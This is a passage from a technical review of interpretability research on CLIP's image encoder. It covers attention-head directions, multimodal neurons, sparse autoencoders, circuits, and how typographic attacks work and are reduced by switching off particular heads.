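To name an output direction, SITH projects it into the joint space and approximates it as a combination of a few concepts with positive weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public database with about 1.35 million entries. SITH first picks the concept most similar to the direction. It then scores each further candidate on how well it matches the part of the direction not yet explained and how close it is in meaning to the concepts already picked. Without the second criterion, the approximation is more accurate, but SITH tends to return unrelated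 words.

Gentile and colleagues analysed the same OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 as Gandelsman and colleagues, so we can compare the results head by head. For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan's first sentence was "Image with a pair of subjects", and SITH's strongest direction consists of "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". For head 7 of layer 22, TextSpan's sentences were about the four seasons, and SITH's strongest direction is about winter. This agreement is good evidence that the themes don't come from the choice of images, but it can't rule out errors in CLIP's text encoder, which both methods use to name the themes.

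SITH still uses some image data, because it reduces the effect of the modality gap by subtracting an average image vector that Gentile and colleagues computed from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures. It also still depends on a list of candidates, though the list from ConceptNet is nearly 400 times as long as TextSpan's.

Smaller units allow more selective changes. On Waterbirds, a language model rated how strongly each direction's concepts related to background or location, and Gentile and colleagues set the strength of the related ones to zero:

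| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Location heads removed whole (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Location directions removed (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The advantage over removing whole heads is under 3 points on one dataset. The random control is also easier to beat than the one from 2023, which was the best of five runs.

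The same procedure did much less for unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues suppressed directions related to violence, nudity and similar topics, and tested whether an unsafe text query would retrieve the safe version of a picture. The success rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%, while Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3%. One possible reason is that the weights show what a head can add to the class token, but how much it adds for a given picture also depends on the patch tokens and the attention weights. Information about violence may also reach the image vector through directions not named for it.

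## Neurons, sparse features and circuits

Late attention heads pass on information that earlier layers have put into the patch tokens. To trace it back, researchers have examined single neurons, directions in the residual stream that a second network learns to identify, and the connections between a model's components.

### Multimodal neurons

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP's ResNets, the convolutional versions of its image encoder. They described neurons that respond to images of the same subject, even when the images look very different. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. Goh and colleagues compared it with a neuron that Quiroga and colleagues had recorded in the human brain in 2005, which responded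 to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

The image encoder never receives any text, so the word "multimodal" may mislead. It has to recognise the written word "spider" from the shapes of the letters in the pixels, and matching images to captions during training encouraged it to represent the word and the animal similarly.

Goh and colleagues collected the pictures that activated each neuron most, and also generated pictures by adjusting pixels until the neuron responded strongly. Because the pictures that activate a neuron most can make it look more specific than it is, they also hand-labelled pictures with weaker activations for a neuron that responded to Donald Trump. Pictures of Trump produced the strongest responses, and pictures of associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker ones. Other neurons responded to other famous people, regions of the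 world or emotions.

### How a neuron reaches the image vector

CLIP's transformers need a separate analysis. Their MLPs have little direct effect on the image vector, and a neuron that is active on a patch token has no direct effect, because its output can reach the vector only through an attention head in a later layer.

In 2024, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured this route in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Suppose that neuron *n* has activation *p<sub>i</sub>* on token *i*. It adds *p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>n</sub>* to that token, where *w<sub>n</sub>* is a vector of output weights that stays the same for every token and picture. Each later head *h* in layer *l* multiplies this by the attention weight *a* and the head's matrix *W* and adds the result to the class token. Summing over later heads and tokens, and projecting into the joint space with *P*, gives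 the neuron's second-order effect:

$$\varphi_n=\sum_{l,h}\sum_i p_i\,a_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}\,w_n$$

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch token, and two later heads give that token attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If the dot products of *PWw<sub>n</sub>* with the prompt "ship" are 0.03 and 0.01 for the two heads, the neuron adds 2 × (0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.02 to the similarity. At the usual scale of 100, that multiplies the odds of "ship" by about seven, although the neuron's direct effect is zero. The formula omits any influence the neuron has by changing attention weights or acting through later MLPs.

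For each neuron, the second-order effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the joint space approximated it well. The formula makes it plausible that a single direction would suffice, because within one head the effect is always a multiple of the same vector, and the image only changes how much each head contributes.

Gandelsman and colleagues then described each neuron's direction as a combination of a few texts. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They used this overlap to mass-produce misleading pictures by having an image generator draw things that share neurons with the wrong category. CLIP misclassified these pictures, which is better evidence for the descriptions than their plausibility alone.

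### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. This can work because few of the concepts occur in any one picture. If this explanation is right, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers need to find the directions instead.

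A sparse autoencoder tries to do that. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, write it as two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. For an activation *v* taken from CLIP, it computes

$$f=\sigma\big(W_e(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_d f+b$$

Here *f* is a long list of feature activations, and each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

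$$\mathcal L=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in reconstructing *v*. The other term adds up the feature activations, so it favours reconstructions that use few features. Suppose that *v* is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The horizontal and vertical directions together reproduce *v* with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. The diagonal direction alone reproduces *v* with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours it.

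A Top-K autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *K* largest activations. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first small group of features must give a usable reconstruction on its own, and larger groups then refine it.

None of these objectives requires a feature to make sense to a person or to influence CLIP's output, so researchers have to test for both afterwards.

The number of features in use also depends on the researcher's choices. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which represents each token with 768 numbers. Patch tokens typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with about 20 to 50 for tokens in the language model GPT-2. Patches at the centre of the image activated more features than those at the edges. The class token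 activated few features in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7, which fits its role of gathering information about the whole image.

Joseph and colleagues infer that vision and language models differ fundamentally in how sparse their representations are. But such comparisons are difficult because the number of active features depends on the penalty λ. In their autoencoders for the MLP output of layer 3, reducing λ tenfold raised the average number of active features from 417 to 1,978 and the share of variance explained from 78% to 98%. The original vector has only 768 numbers, so it is hard to call the larger set of features sparse.

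A dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, a language model, with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Fel and colleagues described similar instability in large vision models the same year. A feature that appears in one dictionary may still be real and useful, but its absence from another is weak evidence of what CLIP represents, and no dictionary is a full inventory.

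### Testing whether a feature has one meaning

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. With tens of thousands of features, they need an automated score. CLIP is convenient for scoring how well pictures match each other or a word, but the test is circular when the features also come from CLIP. If CLIP wrongly represents two kinds of object as similar, a feature that mixes them up will still score as coherent.

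Pach and colleagues reduce this problem by using DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, to judge CLIP's features. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature. If *s<sub>nm</sub>* is the cosine similarity of two pictures according to the judge, and *ã* is a feature's activation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

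$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that responds to few pictures could never score close to 1, but many such features do in the results.

For example, two pictures of koalas might have a similarity of 0.9, and a picture of ice hockey might have a similarity of 0.1 to each. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and 0.1 on the hockey picture scores 0.75. Swapping the activations on the second koala and the hockey picture lowers the score to 0.18.

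In the tested layers of ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the best original "neuron" scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream or the image vector, unlike the MLP neurons in the work on second-order effects. A coordinate has some value for every picture, so after rescaling, the score averages over nearly all pairs and comes out close to the similarity of two random pictures, even if the coordinate's highest values have a clear meaning.

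The best features are also atypical, since average scores were at most 0.23 and were much lower in layer 11 than near the end of the network. The maximum score in a very large dictionary means little, because a feature that responded only to two near-duplicates would score almost 1.

Sparser dictionaries had higher scores but reconstructed CLIP's activations less accurately:

| Features active at once | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity score |
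|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.07 |

Pach and colleagues used 20 active features in most experiments. With that many, the reconstruction in this comparison left out a third of the variance, so the explanation also leaves out whatever CLIP encodes in that third.

To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the 16 pictures that most activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, little better than chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when the scores were far apart.

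Replacing DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model as the judge hardly changed the agreement with people. All the scores rose because two random pictures have a similarity of about 0.48 in CLIP, but the autoencoder features still scored higher. The circularity doesn't seem to have produced the result, at least for this comparison.

The human check supports the score as a measure of visual similarity, but images can share a meaning without looking alike. A neuron that responded to a spider, the word "spider" and Spider-Man would probably get a low score from DINOv2 and from people asked which pictures look alike. The score may therefore miss the kind of neuron that made CLIP's neurons interesting in 2021.

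### Steering CLIP with its features

A feature can have a clear meaning without affecting the image vector CLIP produces. To test a feature's influence, researchers change its activation, decode the result and run the rest of the network.

Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to 150, a value beyond which further increases changed nothing, on every token of a picture. They then compared the image vector with 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities. A feature's steerability is

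$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\big)^2$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) and *P̃<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) are the probabilities of word *w* for picture *i* before and after the change. If the probability was thinly spread before and steering moves all of it to one word, *S* is about 1. If ten words share it equally, *S* is about 0.1, which is the threshold they chose for calling a feature steerable.

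Of 12,000 features tested in layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 were steerable. About 100 of these moved almost all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". In deeper layers generally, 10 to 15% of features were steerable. The proportion was similar for the 768 original coordinates, but the dictionary has many more features, so it offers thousands more steerable units.

A quarter of the features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the coordinates. This makes the features more useful for controlling a particular concept. But they reached fewer words per unit, since 64 times as many features reached only 11 times as many words.

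The measure also doesn't account for how the words relate, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two synonyms equally. Some features with low scores may be meaningful too. One spread its effect over "sand", "desert", "beach" and similar words, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary had no single word for it. A response when a feature is set to 150 also doesn't show that CLIP relies on that feature at the values that occur in ordinary pictures, and Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that such strong steering may push the network outside its normal range.

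Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features with clear meanings are also the ones that steer a model's output. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 22 of the 336-pixel ViT-L/14, the layer whose patch tokens LLaVA uses. They used CLIP-Dissect to label each feature and score how well the label fitted. They then gave LLaVA a blank white picture, activated one feature, and asked it to say in one word what the picture showed. A separate language model measured how close that word was to the label.

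| | Steering above average | Steering below average |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits better than average | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Label fits worse than average | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Of the features whose labels fitted well, 49% steered better than average, compared with 41% of the others. A clear meaning is therefore a very weak sign that a feature can control the output. The proportions were similar for a dictionary of DINOv2's features, tested with a different language model.

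Some of the apparent steering failures may be labelling errors. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to label what are here CLIP's own features, and a feature that reliably makes LLaVA answer "pencil" gets a low steering score if its label is "ruler". Pach and colleagues had instead compared LLaVA's answers with the pictures that most activated each feature. When LLaVA was given a white picture, steering raised the average similarity from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, random pairs of pictures and category names scored about 0.19 and correct pairs 0.28. This similarity was also measured with CLIP, so their test wasn't independent of CLIP either.

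The dictionary also lacked many concepts a user might want. In one list of 1,197 visual concepts, 96% were the best label for at least one feature. In two larger lists of ImageNet-related concepts, only 55 to 73% were, even though the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet images.

Kulkarni and colleagues propose a hybrid, the concept-bottleneck sparse autoencoder, to fill the gaps. They delete the features with the lowest combined scores, keep 30,000, and add units for concepts that the user names. They train each new unit to match CLIP's zero-shot scores for its concept and to help restore the reconstruction quality lost by deleting features. During training, they also feed the reconstruction back through the new units, which must still detect the right concepts.

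| LLaVA with CLIP | Fit of the label | Steering from a white picture |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete hybrid | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from deleting features that had scored badly, which necessarily raises the average. The new units add concepts the user was missing, but they steer less well than the features that were kept. Their high score for label fit is weak evidence, because one CLIP model supplied the training targets and another did the scoring.

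### Suppressing unwanted features

Researchers can use these dictionaries to remove a spurious cue. Joseph and colleagues compared each feature's average activation on pictures with and without the cue, then set to zero the features whose averages differed enough. They tried this on Waterbirds, where the cue was the background, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where hair colour interfered with classifying people as male or female.

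They tested layers 0 to 11 one at a time and used separate validation images to choose the threshold for selecting features. Under a strict rule, the threshold had to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a looser rule, accuracy in other groups could drop by up to 4% if worst-group accuracy improved.

| | Worst group, unchanged | Strict rule, best layer | Looser rule, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
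| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The spacing of the reported CelebA accuracies suggests that the worst group had 180 pictures, so the improvement would be six pictures. The looser rule gives a more convincing result. Removing random features never raised worst-group accuracy above 78.9% on CelebA or 22.6% on Waterbirds, and removing residual-stream coordinates by the same procedure reached only 80.6% and 22.4%.

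Joseph and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that middle layers separate concepts best across three tasks. The best layer for Waterbirds under the strict rule is near the start of the network. For the remaining task, resisting typographic attacks, they tested only the last layer. They suggest that diffuse properties such as landscape are easiest to isolate in early layers, before other features mix with them, and localised ones such as blond hair later. This is plausible, but they have only one example of each.

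Removing 495 features that were more active on pictures with added words raised accuracy on three sets of typographic attacks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. An earlier defence, which learns an extra token for the text prompts, did better on two of the attack sets and a point worse on the third. Combining the two defences gave the best or equal-best result on all three.

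### Fine-tuning through sparse features

Sparse features can also limit what fine-tuning changes. In the method of Morelli and colleagues, the dictionary comes from the original CLIP model and stays fixed. For each training picture, they compare the image representation and its sparse features before and after the update, and add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}\lvert s_k\rvert$$

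Δ*r* is the change in the representation, Δ*s* is the change in the activations of the *p* features, and *s*⁰ contains the original activations. The first term penalizes changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalizes activating features that were inactive for the same picture in the original model. Fine-tuning can then distinguish a fire engine from a pickup truck by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint", both features that CLIP already applied to the picture.

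Morelli and colleagues report robustness that matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. However, they find that penalising the squared length of Δ*r*, without a dictionary, recovers most of that robustness. This simpler penalty left the overall geometry of the representations almost unchanged but preserved only 67% of the original features. The dictionary's main advantage may therefore be that users can see and control which features change.

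Their earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning preserves only 19% of features should also be treated with some caution. After this fine-tuning, the original dictionary's reconstruction error exceeded the variance of the representations, so the dictionary no longer fitted the model. A concept that survived but moved to a new direction would count as lost.

### Circuits

Features and neurons show what a component responds to, but not which later components use its output. A circuit is a part of the network sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of edges, each running from one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to a later component that receives its output through the residual stream.

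To keep the search manageable, they treat all the heads in a layer as one receiver, while each head remains a separate sender. By this definition, ViT-B/32 has about 2,000 edges. The search for a circuit that recognises zebras works as follows:

1. Take up to 128 pictures of zebras that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the zebra and filling the hole with plausible background.
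3. Run the model on both versions and record what every component adds to the residual stream.
4. Replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the corrupted run, and measure how much the score for "zebra" changes.
5. If the change is below a threshold, leave the replacement in place and drop the edge from the circuit. Otherwise restore the edge.
6. Continue through the remaining edges.

The input to a component *v* is then a mixture of the two runs:

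$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here *r<sub>u</sub>* is the output of sender *u*, *x* and *x̃* are the original and corrupted pictures, and *i<sub>uv</sub>* is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't.

Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model performs almost as well when only the circuit's edges carry the original signal. They measure performance by classification accuracy, which differs from the score used to choose the edges. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, fewer than 10% of the edges gave almost perfect accuracy. Circuits for OpenCLIP were also small. They were roughly ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients.

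This measure of faithfulness is fairly lenient. It uses only pictures of the target category, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score. The edges outside the circuit also carry information about the savannah in the background, which may help produce the right answer. Żukowska and colleagues report that merging the circuits for two categories produced a circuit that could distinguish between those categories without further training, which is partial evidence that the circuits don't just give the same answer for every image.

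Circuits for similar categories overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for one breed of corgi shares many edges with the circuit for the other, and the revolver circuit is closest to those for rifles. Repeated searches for the same category, using different samples of pictures, return circuits that overlap only partly. Their overlap, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits, was 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common would score 0.67.

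Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, where several routes can do the same job. That would fit the finding that several heads often encode the same property. If either of two redundant edges is enough, the search would drop the first one it visits and then have to keep the other, so the order of visits could also matter. Either way, a single search gives one sufficient set of edges, and others may work as well.

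To disable a circuit, they don't cut its edges. They estimate how each sender's output *h* differs on average between pictures with and without the unwanted content, and subtract that direction *v* in proportion to its presence:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v$$

This correction lowered the share of successful typographic attacks with large text on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers had chosen the strength α to reduce successful attacks by about 90%, so the more informative result is the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 57.0% to 55.8%. For attacks with text around the border, the drop was about seven points. Applying the correction to random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect. Because the correction changes the senders' output, the experiment is better evidence for the choice of components than for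 the choice of individual edges.

Żukowska and colleagues also disabled circuits for three kinds of gun and tested the model on RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts words related to danger into captions to disrupt image-text search. The model retrieved manipulated items about 5% of the time, down from 11.7%, while ordinary retrieval stayed the same or improved slightly. They interpret this as disabling the pathway that the manipulation exploits. A simpler explanation is that removing weapon-related content from the image vectors makes them less similar to any caption that mentions a weapon.

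## Why written words can override the picture

If someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. OpenAI's 2021 announcement *Multimodal neurons* called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper. Researchers have since traced the failure to particular attention heads and reduced it by switching those heads off. They have not come as far in tracing any other CLIP failure to its cause inside the network and repairing it there.

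### The attack of 2021

In their 2021 study of CLIP's ResNets, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues measured how often the attack works. They wrote the same text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted the attack as successful when the classifier rated the target category most likely. Without the added text, the classifier got 74.2% of the pictures right.

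| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These rates don't measure how well an arbitrary word would do, because Goh and colleagues picked words that worked. They found some by trying short category names and others by looking for neurons that responded to particular text. For example, one neuron responded to piggy banks and to "$$$", so the dollar signs could activate it without a piggy bank in the picture.

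The classifier in this test was a linear probe on the image features and didn't use the text encoder. The written word therefore changes the image features themselves, so the problem can't come only from comparing the word with a prompt that contains it.

### Why training rewards reading

The contrastive loss rewards the model for using anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption. Suppose a batch contains photographs of two similar shops, captioned "Rosa's Bakery" and "Miller's Bakery". Both have bread in the window, so the model needs another clue to match each photograph to its caption, such as the sign above the door. Training then raises the similarity between a picture that contains the letters "Rosa" and a text that contains the name.

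Reading the words in a picture helps CLIP as long as they agree with the picture's subject, as they usually do on signs and packaging. Pictures of a cat with "goose" written across it are presumably rare on the web, so training does little to make the encoder rank the animal above the word. This is consistent with the earlier finding that DINOv2, which learned without captions, does far worse than CLIP on questions about text in photographs. A more direct test would compare CLIP models trained with and without pictures that contain text.

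A written word can change CLIP's answer without erasing the object from the image vector. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.27 with the prompt "A photo of a cat." and 0.20 with "A photo of a goose." At the usual scale of 100, "cat" gets a probability of 99.9%. If adding the written word "Goose" raises the second similarity by 0.08 and leaves the first unchanged, "goose" wins with 73%. Soon after the attack became known, users found that better prompts, such as one that mentions the piece of paper, made these errors much less frequent. That would be hard to explain if the image vector no longer encoded the object.

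Newer models also have this problem. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models tested on SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs containing misleading text.

Work on defences mostly uses smaller collections:

| Dataset | Pictures | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | Mostly sticky notes, over 100 categories |
| Disentangling | 180 | Handwritten sticky notes on everyday objects |
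| PAINT | 110 | Handwritten sticky notes on everyday objects |
| ImageNet-100-Typo | A version of ImageNet-100 | Another category's name, printed at a random position |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D | 5,000 | Neon signs, speech balloons, watermarks and other text added by an image editor |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-category subset of ImageNet. A single picture changes the score by 0.6 percentage points on Disentangling and 0.9 on PAINT, so small differences on these two sets mean little.

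### Where the word enters the class token

In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers at which written words reach the class token in five OpenCLIP transformers, from ViT-B to the 48-layer ViT-bigG. They used ImageNet-100-Typo to train two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object in the picture and the other to predict the written word.

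The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly throughout the first half of the network and then improved abruptly, reaching over 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. Within a layer, both probes tended to improve after attention and get worse after the MLP. The improvement after attention is expected, since image information can reach the class token only through attention heads. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard some of that information.

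A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they next looked for the heads that bring the words in. They took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added text at the bottom, over the two lowest rows of patches. Each head *h* gets a score for the share of its attention that goes to those patches:

$$T_h=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}a^h_t(x)}{\sum_{t}a^h_t(x)}$$

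Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the attention weight from the class token to patch *t*, and the sums exclude the class token's attention to itself. In a grid of 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly over the picture would score 2/14, or about 0.14. Most heads in ViT-B showed no particular preference. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and the word probe began to improve sharply only after the layers containing these heads.

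This score has a weakness. The added text is always at the bottom, so a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score high. Hufe and colleagues therefore use the score only to decide the order in which to test heads:

1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Remove the next head on the list, together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without added words.
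3. If accuracy on the pictures with words doesn't improve, put the head back and move on. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
4. If accuracy on ordinary pictures is now a full percentage point or more below the original model's, stop without removing the head. Otherwise leave it out and return to step 2.

Removing a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. Its contributions to the patch tokens stay as they were.

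The search removed 8 heads from ViT-B and 24 to 29 from each larger model. The highest published share is 10.1%, for 29 of 288 heads in ViT-L. But a total of 288 assumes 12 heads in each of the 24 layers, and ViT-L/14 has 16 per layer, or 384 in total. Either the true share is 7.6%, or the search left out a quarter of the heads.

Accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo rose by 17 to 22 points, with the largest gain in ViT-g, from 46.70% to 68.76%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures rose slightly in ViT-B and fell by less than a point in the other four models. The largest loss on any ordinary pictures was 1.74 points, for ViT-L at recognising types of aircraft. The search had used printed words, but accuracy also rose on pictures with handwritten sticky notes, by 9 to 31 points on Disentangling, so the selected heads probably don't respond only to the fonts in the synthetic pictures.

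### Turning the attack up and down

Removing a head shows what happens without it. Hufe and colleagues also tested whether they could vary the strength of the attack by varying how much these heads take from the picture. In each selected head, they fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the rest:

$$a'_{\text{cls}}=\alpha,\qquad a'_t=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}$$

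Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to a patch with text and 0.3 to the other patches. With α set to 0.4, the text patch gets 0.4 and the other patches get 0.2. With α set to 1, the head gives no attention to any image patch.

Raising α made the model less likely to choose the written word, and lowering it made the attack stronger. The published figure's caption incorrectly states that a higher α increases attention to the patches. This contradicts both the formula and the discussion of the results.

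Head 5 of layer 6 in ViT-B suggests why attention to the class token matters. This head had the highest text score in the model, and it attended more to patches when a picture contained added text. Without text, its attention shifted toward the class token. Its attention to patches was also high for some supposedly text-free pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright notices. The head's total attention to the patches was a fair text detector by itself. In about 89% of random pairs of one picture with added text and one without, it was higher for the picture with text.

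Together, these experiments show that the heads carry information about written words to the class token and that the attack depends on these heads. The experiments do not show where the network recognizes what the letters spell. Many layers have already processed a patch token by the time a late head reads it, and those layers may have combined separate letters into a word.

### Skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues applied the same method to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions. They added diagnostic labels as text to pictures from four collections, so a picture of a malignant lesion might carry the word "benign". They used one of the collections, ISIC2019, to choose the heads.

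| Collection | Ordinary pictures | With misleading text | With misleading text, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The first two rows have two possible answers, and the other two have seven or eight. Removing the heads undid most of the damage on the melanoma pictures but less than a third on HAM10k. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly in two collections and by 4.5 points on HAM10k, and fell by 0.3 points on ISIC2019. ISIC2019 includes pictures from BCN20k and HAM10k, so the tests on these three collections aren't entirely independent.

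An attacker would need to get the text into a clinical photograph, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that could happen. But it does show that further training on medical pictures hadn't removed the weakness.

### From attention to content

A head can attend to a patch containing text but pass on information other than the word. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore score heads by both where they attend and what information they take from each patch.

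Choose a direction *u* in the space of a head's values, and let *V<sub>j</sub>* be the dot product of token *j*'s value with *u*. The head's output along *u* is then the weighted average *F* = Σ *a<sub>j</sub>V<sub>j</sub>*. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is the attention score of token *j* before the scores become weights, the effect of attending slightly more to that token is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(V_j-F)$$

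For example, a head might divide its attention equally between a text patch with *V* = 2 and an object patch with *V* = 0. Then *F* is 1. The text patch gets 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the object patch gets −0.5, so only the text patch pushes the output towards *u*, although both have the same attention weight.

Liu and colleagues test whether a head specialises in text by averaging the positive values over the patches with text and over the remaining patches, then dividing the first average by the sum of the two. If the averages are 0.09 and 0.01, this normalised Text Attribution Score is 0.9. They don't know in advance which directions matter, so they try 16 random ones for every dimension of the head and average the scores. A head has so few dimensions that some random directions should be close to a meaningful one. Finding the heads took 1,280 pictures and less than a minute per model.

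The same group's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* replaces the random directions with features from a sparse dictionary. Each attention head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to one head, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder for an attention layer mixes the outputs of all its heads. A shared decoder is trained to reproduce the output of the whole layer. The group trained these dictionaries for the last fifth of the layers.

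The features also make a second measure possible, which needs neither labels nor pictures with added text. For each feature, the group collected the pictures that activate it most and averaged the cosine similarities of their CLIP image vectors, taking every pair of different pictures:

$$\text{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats has a high Clarity Score because pictures of Siamese cats have similar vectors. A feature for text may respond to book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little else in common, so its score is low. The group averages the scores of each head's features and selects every head whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer. It sets α to 1 in those heads.

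Written words can also distort the results when CLIP is used to score its own features. When the group added words from a set of five to the scoring pictures, CLIP rated pictures with the same word as similar, and the text features received high Clarity Scores. For ViT-H/14, the rank correlation between the scores and the heads' measured effects dropped from 0.28 to zero. Scoring the same sets of pictures with DINOv2 avoided the problem.

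The separate encoders matter only for the Clarity Score. With one dictionary for all heads, the Clarity Score's correlation with the heads' effects fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14. The Text Attribution Score worked about as well with the shared dictionary, but a simple ratio of gradients, which uses no dictionary, ranked the heads better than the Text Attribution Score did. Someone who can add text to a set of pictures therefore hardly needs sparse features for this task.

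### How well the repair works

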